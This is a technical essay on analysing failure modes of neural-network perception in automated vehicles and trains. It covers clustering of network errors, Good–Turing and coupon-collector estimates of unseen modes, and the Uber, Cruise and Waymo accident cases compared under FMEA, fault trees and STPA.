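A detector that only reports whether there is a pedestrian ahead can make two kinds of error, a missed detection and a false alarm. This list is complete because there are only four combinations of whether a pedestrian is there and whether the detector reports one, and the other two are correct. The engineers must, however, treat an answer that comes too late as no answer.

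This proof works for any detector. A detector that errs once in a million images has exactly the same list as one that guesses at random, and an analyst can write the list before anyone has built either detector. Designers can still use it to ask whether the car would cope with a missed detection, whatever its cause. But they can't use it to work out how often to expect a miss, which images to collect, or whether the fog that blinds the camera will also blind a second sensor.

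Rows about conditions help with all of these questions, but nobody can show that they cover everything. A complete list exists in principle, because a trained network is a fixed formula, and engineers could run it on every possible input and record the ones it gets wrong. But there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. Checking them at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years, and somebody would have to supply the right answer for each. An analyst would then have to describe groups of the failed images in words to make worksheet rows, and those descriptions may leave out some of the images that the network gets wrong.

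Mathematical proof techniques can cover whole regions of inputs at once. Somebody first has to define the region, though, and nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are pedestrians. (If they could, they wouldn't need the network.)

### A grid of conditions

One compromise is to pick a few properties of the scene and list all their combinations. Five kinds of weather, three kinds of light, four postures, three degrees of concealment and four distances give 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 720 combinations, or cells. If each property includes the value "other", the grid covers every pedestrian. Engineers can also learn when the detector fails by measuring its miss rate in each cell. To show with 95% confidence that the rate in a cell is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 independent images from that cell without a miss, or about 2.2 million images for the whole grid.

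However, the list of properties can always be extended. This grid omits clothing and what the pedestrian is carrying, for example. Adding one more property with five values would bring the number of cells to 3,600. The value "other" makes the grid complete only in the sense that the catch-all entry made the Defense Department's checklist complete.

A grid can also miss a failure mode even when it contains all the right words. *HiBug2* (2025) describes a program that tags the objects in images and searches for combinations of tags with many errors. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran it on the mistakes of several object detectors, which three computer vision researchers had sorted into 21 groups. The program produced 3,666 combinations of one, two or three tags and recovered 15 of the 21 groups (71%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to the nature of tags. One of the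 groups was "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and the tags "bicycle" and "occluded" don't record what is hiding the bicycle. Another was a dumpster mistaken for a truck because the two look alike.

So the middle level doesn't solve the problem, but it allows a more modest claim. An assessor can check the claim "we tested all combinations of these five properties" but not "we considered every condition".

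### What nuclear engineers settled for

In 1975, the US nuclear regulator published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study estimated the risk of reactor accidents with fault trees and event trees. An event tree follows an accident forward from its first failure. Critics asked how the team could know that it had included every way for an accident to happen.

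A group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the regulator and reported in 1978. The group accepted that such trees can't be complete in a mathematical sense, and said analysts should provide reasonable assurance that what they left out contributes little to the risk. It could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it found that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. Even so, the group thought the method was sound and wanted the regulator to use it more widely.

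This seems like the right standard for neural networks too. Something is almost certainly missing from the list, so the useful question is how much the missing part matters. Reactor analysts can use the physics of pipes and pumps to support a claim that it matters little, but an analyst with a perception network needs other evidence.

Hospital studies in which separate groups analysed the same process suggest that even a diligent team can produce an incomplete list. In 2009 Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two groups carry out FMEAs on the use of two antibiotics, and only 17% of the failures appeared on both lists. In 2014 Potts and colleagues compared two workshops on a clinic for patients on blood thinners. One used a hospital version of FMEA and found 72 risks, and the other used a structured what-if method and found 61. Each workshop found fewer than half of the risks the other found.

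Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If two searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ items, of which $m$ are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \, n_2}{m}$$

With an overlap of at most 30, the estimate for the clinic is at least 61 × 72 / 30, or about 146 risks. The workshops together found about 103, so more than 40 would be on neither list. The estimate is rough because two biases pull it in opposite directions. Obvious risks turn up in both workshops, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low, while differences in what the workshops treated as part of the process make it too high. Analysts of neural networks could easily run the same check by having two teams analyze the same detector separately.

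### Sorting a network's mistakes

Analysts of neural networks, unlike hospital staff, can collect thousands of failures without hurting anyone. Fahmy, Pastore, Briand and others at the University of Luxembourg have developed several methods that group such failures by common cause.

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) starts with the images that a network got wrong. A second network, trained on ordinary photographs, turns each image into 512 numbers, so that images with similar content have similar numbers. These are compressed to 256, and a clustering program looks for dense groups of images with similar numbers. An engineer looks at about five images from each cluster and decides what they have in common. In the paper's example, a network that watches a driver's head position had made 1,580 mistakes. The program sorted them into 20 clusters,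 so the engineer needed to look at about 100 images.

The group's older method compares which parts of the network contributed most to each wrong answer, instead of comparing the images. It requires access to the network's internals, which a car maker that buys a finished network may not have.

Measuring how many causes such methods recover requires knowing the causes in advance. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, therefore created failures with known causes. They took images a network had classified correctly and altered them until it failed, for example by adding blur, darkness, sunglasses or a hand in front of the face. They mixed these with images the network had got wrong without any alteration and tried 99 combinations of methods on six networks. They counted a cause as found if at least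 90% of the images in some cluster had it.

When all causes were equally common, the best combination found all 29 and the next best found 28. Results were worse when some causes were rarer than others. The table shows four combinations. "Common" causes account for at least about 18% of a network's failures, and "less common" causes account for less.

| Image features from | Clustering method | Common causes found | Less common causes found |
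|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | DBSCAN | 100% | 85% |
| Inception-V3 | DBSCAN | 99% | 82% |
| ResNet-50 | HDBSCAN | 86% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | K-means | 77% | 34% |

The best combination still found over 90% of the causes that each accounted for 5% to 20% of the failures, but no combination did well on rarer causes. The clustering program needs several similar images to form a cluster. When there are too few, it treats them as noise or puts them in with other images. This is a serious limit for a safety analysis, because a cause behind 1% of the failures may matter more than all the others if it involves pedestrians at night.

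The created causes were probably also easier to find than many real ones, since blur changes the whole picture, while a bent back changes only a small part of it. For three of the networks, Attaoui and colleagues also made assumptions about the causes of the original failures, such as a head turned to an angle on the border between two classes. One combination found all of these assumed causes, though under a looser rule for what counts as found. For the head-position network, the assumed causes cover only 865 of the 1,580 failures. The other 715 have an unknown number of causes, and no recovery rate includes them.

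### Putting the groups into words

Before a cluster can become a worksheet row, an engineer has to identify what its images have in common, and may get this wrong. If all the faces in a cluster point left and have a shadow on one side, the engineer may notice only the direction.

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulator to get an exact description. For each cluster of real images, a search program adjusts the simulator's settings until it produces similar images. The program then looks for similar images that the network gets wrong and others that it gets right. A final program compares the settings of both sets and writes a rule, for example "head turned by more than 60 degrees and light at an angle above 45 degrees". The networks' accuracy fell by up to 80% in the regions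 that such rules described.

An analyst can do much more with a rule like that than with a cluster, including estimating how often drivers turn their heads that far. But a rule can only include things that the simulator can vary. One simulator had 13 settings, which controlled the camera, the lamp, the head position and the choice of face. None of them could put a hand in front of the mouth, so no rule could describe that cause. The other simulator had 23 settings, including age and freckles, but none for sunglasses. The real test images for the two head-position networks also came from a single person, so they couldn't reveal a problem with anyone else's face.

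Recent methods describe the groups in ordinary language. *VISLIX* (2025) lets engineers explore groups of an object detector's failures with written queries. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to suggest conditions in which a detector might fail. They derive more conditions from captions that a vision-language model writes for a sample of the actual pictures. The same model then scores how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition if the detector's errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

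This method produced 102 conditions and recovered 19 of the 21 groups (90%), compared with 15 for the tags. That is impressive, but the same language model that suggested the conditions also judged whether they matched the experts' groups, and it only had to find them related to count a match. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that recall also depends on the matching rule, because one program may split a group that another leaves whole.

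A bigger problem for completeness is that they replaced every detector error outside the experts' groups with the correct answer. This made the scoring cleaner, but the 90% is therefore a share of what the three experts had already noticed. No program could find a failure mode that all three had overlooked, because its errors were no longer in the data.

The method also relies heavily on what is already known. Zhang and colleagues measured how many of the ten best-matching examples for each group belonged to it. The share was 62% with only the language model's suggestions, 21% with only the conditions derived from the pictures, and 73% with both. So most of the benefit came from a language model trained on text about common difficulties, and its suggestions are close to what an experienced analyst would contribute. Rare conditions were also a problem here, as the method reached no conclusion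 about cars hidden behind trees because it had too few examples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that automatically generated conditions may not be complete and that people will have to stay involved.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

None of these methods shows engineers how much they have missed, but statisticians have a way to estimate it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during their codebreaking work in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

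Suppose engineers have logged 500 failures of a perception network and assigned each to a failure mode. Of these failures, 15 belong to modes that occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of a new mode is

$$P(\text{new mode}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{15}{500} = 0.03$$

where $n$ is the number of failures and $f_1$ is the number of modes seen exactly once. To see why this works, take one failure out of the log and ask whether its mode still appears among the other 499. It doesn't if the failure was the only one of its mode. That happens for 15 of the 500, so 3% of the failures would have come as a surprise to someone who had seen all the others. There is no obvious reason why failure number 501 should be very different.

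If the network fails on 1% of demands (the occasions on which the car needs an answer from it), failures of new modes should occur on 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003 of demands, or 3 in 10,000. The Lewis group's standard calls for this kind of figure, which estimates the size of the omitted part without identifying the modes in it.

It is a rough figure, because it depends on only 15 events. A standard approximation for the error also uses the number of modes seen exactly twice, $f_2$:

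$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{f_1(1 - f_1/n) + 2 f_2}}{n}$$

With $f_2 = 4$, this is about 0.95 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 4.9%. The estimate does not show whether the 3% consists of one unknown mode or a thousand, or whether their failures are harmless. An analyst who wants to know about dangerous failures should log those separately, and will have far fewer than 500 failures to work with.

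### Collecting coupons at Bremen

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) address a similar question for driverless freight trains. They propose a test for whether there is a class of obstacles that a network can't detect. The test uses the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets someone has to buy to get every picture in a set.

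They put two images in the same class if one can change gradually into the other while the network keeps classifying it as "obstacle". These classes therefore differ from the usual ones, such as "person" and "car". Every obstacle image that the network recognises falls into one of them, so an obstacle image that fits none is one that the network misses.

If a random obstacle image falls into class $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of images needed to see all $\ell$ classes at least once is

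$$E(X) = \int_0^\infty \Big(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{\ell} \big(1 - e^{-p_i x}\big)\Big)\,dx$$

For three classes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this comes to fewer than seven images. The testers then add a hypothetical class, which the network misses, and assign it a probability $p_u$. They scale down the other probabilities so that the total is still 1, and work out how many images they would need to see every class, including the hypothetical one. If they test that many and the extra class doesn't turn up, they conclude with the chosen confidence that the original set of classes is complete.

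The expected number of images rises from fewer than seven to about 1,000 when $p_u$ = 0.001. The testers need 2,995 images for a 95% chance of seeing all four classes. Almost all of these are needed to find the imaginary class, so the number of known classes hardly matters. At $p_u$ = 0.0001, the testers would need about 30,000 images for the same chance.

"Complete" is therefore too strong a word for the result. The test can show that the network doesn't miss any class of obstacle that makes up at least 0.1% of the images, but it can't rule out a missed class that makes up 0.01%, and it doesn't determine which limit to choose. Gleirscher and colleagues prefer the test to counting misses because counting takes very large samples when the error probability is small, but the coupon test has the same problem. If 2,995 random obstacle images produce no misses, engineers can conclude with 95%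 confidence that the total miss rate is below 0.1%, without dividing anything into classes.

The classes show whether the test images reached every part of what the network has learned to recognise. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, consider this essential for showing that a test has covered a network comprehensively. That is a good argument for using the classes to measure test coverage, but it doesn't help with obstacles outside them.

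### What the estimates take for granted

Both estimates assume that future inputs come from the same source as past ones. For the coupon test, the source is a collection of obstacle photographs that a program samples at random. If the collection has no photograph of a fallen drone on a railway track, the program will never draw one, however many images the testers use. For Good–Turing, the source is the traffic, weather and equipment during the months when engineers kept the log. Logs from the years before electric scooters arrived could not have predicted the share of failures that scooters would cause.

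Engineers can at least check for such changes afterwards by making the estimate from the first 400 failures and comparing it with the next 100. If the estimate was 3% and 12 of the next 100 failures are of new modes, conditions have probably changed and the estimate is out of date.

The log must also contain the failures. Everyone on board notices a false alarm because the car brakes, but nobody notices when the car misses a pedestrian on the pavement unless someone later compares the detector's output with the video. Good–Turing predicts the next entry in the log, so it can't account for a mode that is never recorded, however common that mode is. To get a fair sample, engineers would have to check random stretches of driving in full, including those where nothing seemed to go wrong.

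The most awkward assumption is that the team has an agreed rule for when two failures share a mode. For example, a pedestrian bending down in fog and one crouching in drizzle could count as one mode or two. If the team decides that 12 of its 15 single cases are variants of modes it already knows, three remain, and the estimate drops from 3% to 0.6% without any new data. The estimate is zero if the only modes are "missed detection" and "false alarm", and 100% if every failure counts as its own mode because no two images are identical. The earlier choice between outcomes and conditions therefore affects the estimate, because it changes how finely the team sorts the log.

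Clustering programs don't settle whether a list is complete, because different programs sort the same mistakes into different numbers of clusters. In the study by Attaoui and colleagues, a network that checks whether people wear glasses made roughly 800 mistakes, which the new method sorted into 2 clusters and the older one into 14. For traffic signs, the new method produced 9 clusters and the older one 20. Many of these programs also discard images that have no close neighbours, which are the single cases that the Good–Turing formula depends on. An analyst who applied the formula to the finished clusters would get an estimate of zero because the program had removed those cases.

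A reasonable rule is that two failures share a mode if the same fix removes both. But engineers learn whether it does only after trying the fix. Until then, they should choose a rule before counting, have two people apply it separately, and also report the estimate for a coarser and a finer version of the rule.

### A long tail of rare modes

Even a perfect log leaves a problem that Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University raised for self-driving cars in 2018, under the title *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. If a large part of the risk comes from a very large number of very rare events, finding and fixing them one at a time hardly reduces it. Compare two invented cars that are equally dangerous at the start:

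| | Few modes | Many modes |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown failure modes | 10 | 10,000 |
| Each mode causes one failure per | 100,000 km | 100 million km |
| All of them together cause one failure per | 10,000 km | 10,000 km |
| Failures in 1 million km of testing | About 100 | About 100 |
| Different modes seen | 10 | About 100 |
| Failure rate after fixing those modes | Almost zero | 99% of the original |

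This example generously assumes that every fix works perfectly and never causes new failures. Even so, the second car would need about 69 million km of testing to get rid of half its failures. The Good–Turing estimate would at least warn the team, since it would be close to 99% when nearly all of the second car's 100 failures are the only ones of their mode.

A less extreme tail can still cause problems. Suppose the share of failures caused by the $k$-th most common mode is proportional to $1/k^2$, so that the first mode causes 61% of a network's failures, the second 15% and the third 7%. After $n$ failures, the expected share of future failures that come from unseen modes is about $0.69/\sqrt{n}$. For 500 failures this is 3.1%, almost the same as in the logged example. Reducing that share tenfold requires a hundred times as many failures, so to reach 0.3% engineers would have to log 50,000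 failures, which takes 5 million demands at a failure rate of 1%.

Nobody knows which kind of tail a given perception network has, and it probably depends on where the car drives. Because of this, the usual reply is that a manufacturer can restrict the operating domain. For example, a car restricted to motorways won't meet children chasing a ball out of a garden, and one that isn't driven in fog won't fail to detect people in fog.

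The reply is right that a restriction reduces the risk, but only partly right about the list, which becomes shorter but no easier to finish. If a restriction removes 90% of the second car's failure modes, the car will fail once in 100,000 km instead of once in 10,000. But each of the remaining 1,000 modes is as rare as before, so another million kilometres of testing would find only about 10 of them.

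Physical barriers work better than written restrictions. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that driverless trains have run for decades on secured tracks with screen doors on the platforms, where engineers can neglect unexpected obstacles. Peleska and colleagues give the example of the Paris line Météor, in service since 1998. Designers of such a line don't need a complete list of the things that might wander onto the track, because the barriers also keep out things nobody thought of.

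On a public road, the restriction is only written in a document, so the car has to detect when its conditions are no longer met. This is easy for "only on this route, between ten and four", which takes a satellite receiver and a clock. For "not in fog", the car needs something that recognises fog, often another perception network with failure modes of its own. Some changes also happen inside the boundary. When electric scooters were introduced, a shuttle confined to a single bus lane would have encountered them about as soon as other vehicles did.

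## What do analyses of component failure miss?

No analyst can list every condition, so some accidents will involve one that is missing from the FMEA worksheet. Others may not fit any row that describes a single part. Accident reports help to distinguish the two kinds, because investigators reconstruct what each part of the vehicle did in the last seconds. Comparing the reports with a worksheet gives FMEA an advantage, since the analyst already knows what to look for.

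### Tempe, March 2018

An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. A driving program controlled the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The last column shows where an FMEA could have recorded each event.

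| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | Place in an FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Misclassification |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is | Misclassification |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, changing to unknown and back | Stays put, or drives along the next lane | Intermittent output |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stays put, then rides along the next lane | Misclassification |
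| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays put, partly in the car's lane | Misclassification |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Late output; no row for the braking delay that follows |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | No row: the car starts to slow gently, as designed |

According to the NTSB, the system never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it classified her as a bicycle and, for the first time, located her fully in the car's path. Molloy and McDermid wrote instead that it identified her as a pedestrian at that moment.

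A classification FMEA would have generated "pedestrian taken for a vehicle" automatically, but filling in the effect column is harder. An analyst would probably have assumed that the program could predict the path of anything moving steadily across the road, whatever its class. But the program discarded the pedestrian's track whenever her class changed, so each change left it with a new object of unknown speed. The tracker was working as programmed. An analyst could have listed "tracker loses history" as a failure mode, but would have looked for causes inside the tracker, such as a memory error, and ranked them as rare. The actual cause was that the classifier changed the pedestrian's class several times in four seconds.

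Classifying the pedestrian correctly might not have been enough either. The program assigned no goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could sometimes infer one from their movement. This was an insufficiency of specification, since the prediction software didn't include mid-block crossing as a goal even though Uber's training course prepared operators for it. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely met people crossing mid-block.

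Uber had set the program to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. In an FMEA worksheet, that delay would be a sensible mitigation in the row for false alarms. The delay also makes every late detection worse, but the worksheet has no column that connects one row's mitigation to another row's cause.

Uber also limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at 43 mph. If it had started braking at once within those limits, and the brakes had responded instantly, it would still have hit Herzberg, at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

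### The Tempe crash as a cut set

A fault tree handles this case better. Its top event is the car hitting a pedestrian, and the AND gate beneath it has three inputs: the program doesn't brake in time, Volvo's built-in emergency braking doesn't act, and the operator doesn't act.

Uber had switched off Volvo's collision-avoidance system during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. With that system off, the minimal cut set contained only two failures, the program's and the operator's.

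The operator spent 34% of the driving time looking down at the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. An estimate of 1% for her inattention would have been too low by a factor of 34 on this trip. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that seems to work. Complacency also breaks the independence assumption at the AND gate, because operators become less likely to catch a program's errors as those errors become rarer.

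So the fault tree would have included the accident, though probably with a badly wrong estimate of its likelihood. It would also have shown what Uber lost by cutting the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017.

### San Francisco, October 2023

A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved again and dragged her about 6 metres. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

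The taxi moved because its collision detector reported an impact from the side. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), whether the software pulled the car over or kept it in place depended partly on where the impact was. A detector that distinguishes front, rear, left and right can confuse them in 12 ways. An analyst who worked through all 12 would have had a decent chance of listing "front reported as side; car pulls over instead of staying put". To rate the severity of that failure correctly, the analyst would also have had to consider that someone might be lying under the car.

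Other parts of the accident have no such row in an FMEA worksheet. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. The software did not act on this because nobody had specified that it should predict collisions between other road users. An FMEA lists departures from a function, so it can't list failures of a function that nobody specified. As Koopman points out, braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the taxi's lane would have avoided contact, but the software sent its braking command half a second later. Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as an "insane hypothetical", and a team that thought so would have removed the condition from a worksheet too.

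In a root cause analysis that Cruise filed with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024), the engineering firm Exponent reviewed 19 work orders for the taxi. It found that no detected hardware or software fault had contributed to the accident, and wrote that it could not assign a single root cause.

A conventional fault check did eventually stop the taxi. The pedestrian's legs made a front wheel slip, and the software treated the slip as a loss of driving capability. Without the check, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. The check did not detect that anyone was under the car, but it was there because engineers had considered malfunctions.

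After three weeks of searching driving records and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that distance in three and a half months to three years. Cruise could have run the same simulations before the accident if someone had asked the question. The estimate also depends on describing the condition correctly. Cruise describes a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, whereas Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on the bonnet before the car ran over her.

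### School buses, 2025 and 2026

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Waymo. An incident in Atlanta prompted the investigation. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it.

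Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why cars that had correctly stopped or slowed for a bus drove on too early. The software had long included features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus and moved the car out of the way.

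Neither part had broken. The older feature had been harmless while the predictions didn't trigger it in this situation, and the new prediction method may well have been better on average. An analyst who revised only the rows for the changed part would have had no reason to revisit the row for the unchanged one. Checking every combination is laborious, because 40 features form 780 pairs, not counting groups of three.

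Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. By 17 November, it had finished installing the correction. The corrected software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus.

Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a loading bus and sent a remote assistant the query "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* reports that Austin's school district had already complained about a Waymo car passing a bus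 on 1 December. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, writes that the recall failed to fully address the problem. That seems right, although the January incident had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo had corrected.

An analyst can also easily choose the wrong gate for the remote assistant's check. The car had already stopped, and the assistant's wrong answer released it. If a car obeys the assistant, the check therefore adds a new path to the accident rather than an extra input to an AND gate.

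### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), starts from commands instead of parts. In the *STPA Handbook* of 2018, Leveson and John Thomas set out four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that send commands and receive feedback.
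3. For each command, list the ways in which it could lead to a hazard. These are the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might issue the unsafe command, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

The method assigns every controller a process model, which is its representation of what it controls. Many scenarios arise because this model doesn't match reality, as with the side impact in San Francisco.

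An unsafe control action can take four forms. The table shows each one for the command "hold the car still" when a school bus is nearby.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Controller does not give the command | Car drives past while children are boarding |
| Controller gives the command where it is dangerous | Car stops on a railway crossing behind the bus |
| Controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Car brakes late and stops where the children cross |
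| Controller ends it too soon or keeps it up too long | Car moves off while the stop arm is still out |

The last row describes the Waymo recall. An analyst could have written it years earlier without knowing anything about the prediction software, and it would have remained valid through every software release. It also translates directly into a requirement that the car must not move off while the stop arm is out, which engineers can test before each release. The same diagram should include the remote assistant as a controller whose command is the answer "No". The analyst would then ask what the assistant can see and how long the assistant has to decide. Investigators have not yet explained why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

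Recall notices already describe defects in much the same way. NHTSA (2026) describes Waymo cars that may slow down and then drive into standing water. A letter about another recall six weeks later (NHTSA, 2026) describes cars that may enter a closed motorway construction zone and keep driving. Both describe an unsafe action in a stated context without naming a failed part.

Most of STPA's forms of unsafe control action also appear in the Defense Department's 1980 checklist. An FMEA analyst who treated the whole car as the item and "hold still for a school bus" as its function would produce almost the same rows. STPA's advantage is that it makes the analyst examine the whole car and include the people who give commands.

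It helps less with finding the dangerous context. In his 2013 doctoral thesis at MIT, Thomas proposed tables that combine the possible values of every factor relevant to a command. For Cruise's decision to pull over, four impact locations and two kinds of object, vehicles and vulnerable road users, give eight rows. One row is a frontal impact with a person, so the table covers the San Francisco accident. It doesn't include someone trapped under the car after a real side impact unless the analyst adds "person under the car", which doubles the table to 16 rows. The table is another grid of conditions and has the same weakness.

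### Which method finds more?

Leveson's lectures often cite a comparison of FMEA and STPA on a blood gas analyser, a hospital device. A team spent months on the FMEA and listed 75 accident scenarios. Vincent Balgos, who was still learning STPA, found 175 in two weeks, including scenarios behind a serious recall, which the FMEA had missed. However, Balgos had studied the accident behind the recall for his master's thesis, so he knew what the earlier team had overlooked. The totals also depend on how finely each side divided its scenarios, and they don't show how many scenarios were on both lists. If 50 were, STPA missed 25 of the FMEA's scenarios and the FMEA missed 125 of STPA's. The capture-recapture formula, which estimates a total from the overlap between two samples, would then give about 260 scenarios.

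Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the official fault tree for a Japanese cargo spacecraft in 2014. Using STPA, they found every hazardous scenario in the tree, as well as additional causes. This is stronger evidence because it also covers what both methods found. But the fault tree already existed, and the team included the inventor of STPA.

Independent studies are less one-sided. In 2015, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students apply FMEA, fault trees and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. STPA produced more software safety requirements but took longer, and the students found no method significantly easier to use. Counting software requirements probably favours STPA, and students may not work like experienced analysts. Sulaman and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to a forward collision avoidance system for cars and got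 similar results. Of the systems in these studies, this one is the closest to a perception network.

None of these studies measured the most important outcome, how many later accidents each list had predicted. Engineers could measure this by sealing both analyses before a vehicle goes into service and comparing them with each incident that follows.

### STPA for learned parts

By 2023, Qi and colleagues had surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. They also proposed an extension, DeepSTPA, and tried it on automatic emergency braking. DeepSTPA adds data collection and training to the control diagram and looks for causes within the network's layers. The addition to the diagram partly overlaps with a process FMEA, but it also shows who receives feedback about bad data. The analysis by layers looks less promising, because engineers rarely know what a single layer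 is supposed to do.

In 2023, Rismani and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models at the stages of data preparation, integration with other models, and use. Both methods found technical, social and ethical problems, many of them in the interactions between models, users and development teams. FMEA can therefore find problems in interactions if the analysts choose steps and handovers as their items instead of parts.

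STPA doesn't explain failures inside a network any better than component failure analysis does. In the school bus example, one causal scenario is that the perception network misses the stop arm. To explain why, the analyst again has to list conditions such as low sun, dirt on the lens and a bus of an unfamiliar colour. The analyst can cover every outcome for the commands in the diagram when listing unsafe actions, but can't cover every condition in the causal scenarios.

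### Interactions against numbers

Advocates of STPA can point to all three cases as accidents for which starting the analysis from broken parts is the wrong approach. The Uber car reported no sensor or system failure, Exponent found no contributing fault in the Cruise taxi, and Waymo's recall describes two features that worked as designed but conflicted with each other.

But accident files are a biased sample. If an FMEA leads engineers to add a second brake circuit, and the first circuit later fails without harm, no investigator writes a report. The three cases show that lists of component failures are not enough for these vehicles, but they can't show how many accidents the lists have prevented, or that engineers could safely stop making the lists.

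The other objection is that STPA yields no probability. An analyst can use it to identify the risk that a car will be told to pull over with a person under it, but not to estimate whether this will happen every 10 million miles or every 10 billion. Leveson replies that probabilities for software and human behaviour are mostly guesses, and that a precise-looking guess can lead engineers to dismiss a real hazard. The case of the distracted operator in Tempe supports her argument. Still, a manufacturer with 175 scenarios and the money to address 50 has to decide which come first, and that requires at least an implicit judgement about how often each will happen.

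## How does a neural network get a number in a fault tree?

A manufacturer can decide which of 175 scenarios to address first with only a rough idea of how often each will happen. But an analyst needs a probability for every basic event in a fault tree to calculate the probability of the top event. Aircraft engineers have the most explicit rules about which parts are assigned a probability.

### Why software normally has no number

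Aircraft engineers limit how often each dangerous condition may occur, with stricter limits for conditions that could do more harm. The limit for "minor" conditions, which slightly reduce safety margins or slightly increase the crew's workload, is one occurrence in 1,000 flight hours. The engineers then use a fault tree to divide the limit among the parts of the system. Pai explains that only hardware gets a share. Software instead gets a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously the developers must work, and the recommended practice leaves software errors out of the tree.

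Leaving software out of the calculation makes sense for a conventional program. An error in the program is either there or not, and a team that knew an error well enough to say how often it causes a failure would correct it. Leaving software out has the same effect as giving it a failure probability of zero, which the team has to justify through its development process.

The team knows from its own tests that a neural network's failure probability is not zero, so Pai enters the network's insufficient performance in the fault tree as a basic event with its own probability.

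SAE International's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 are still preparing the industry's joint standard. The two organizations' slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), present its seventh draft. According to the slides, a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and accepted errors. The first statement seems to rule out a failure probability, but the two are compatible if "correct" means that the network stays within a permitted error rate. Someone then has to derive that rate from the limit for the whole system, which Pai tries to do.

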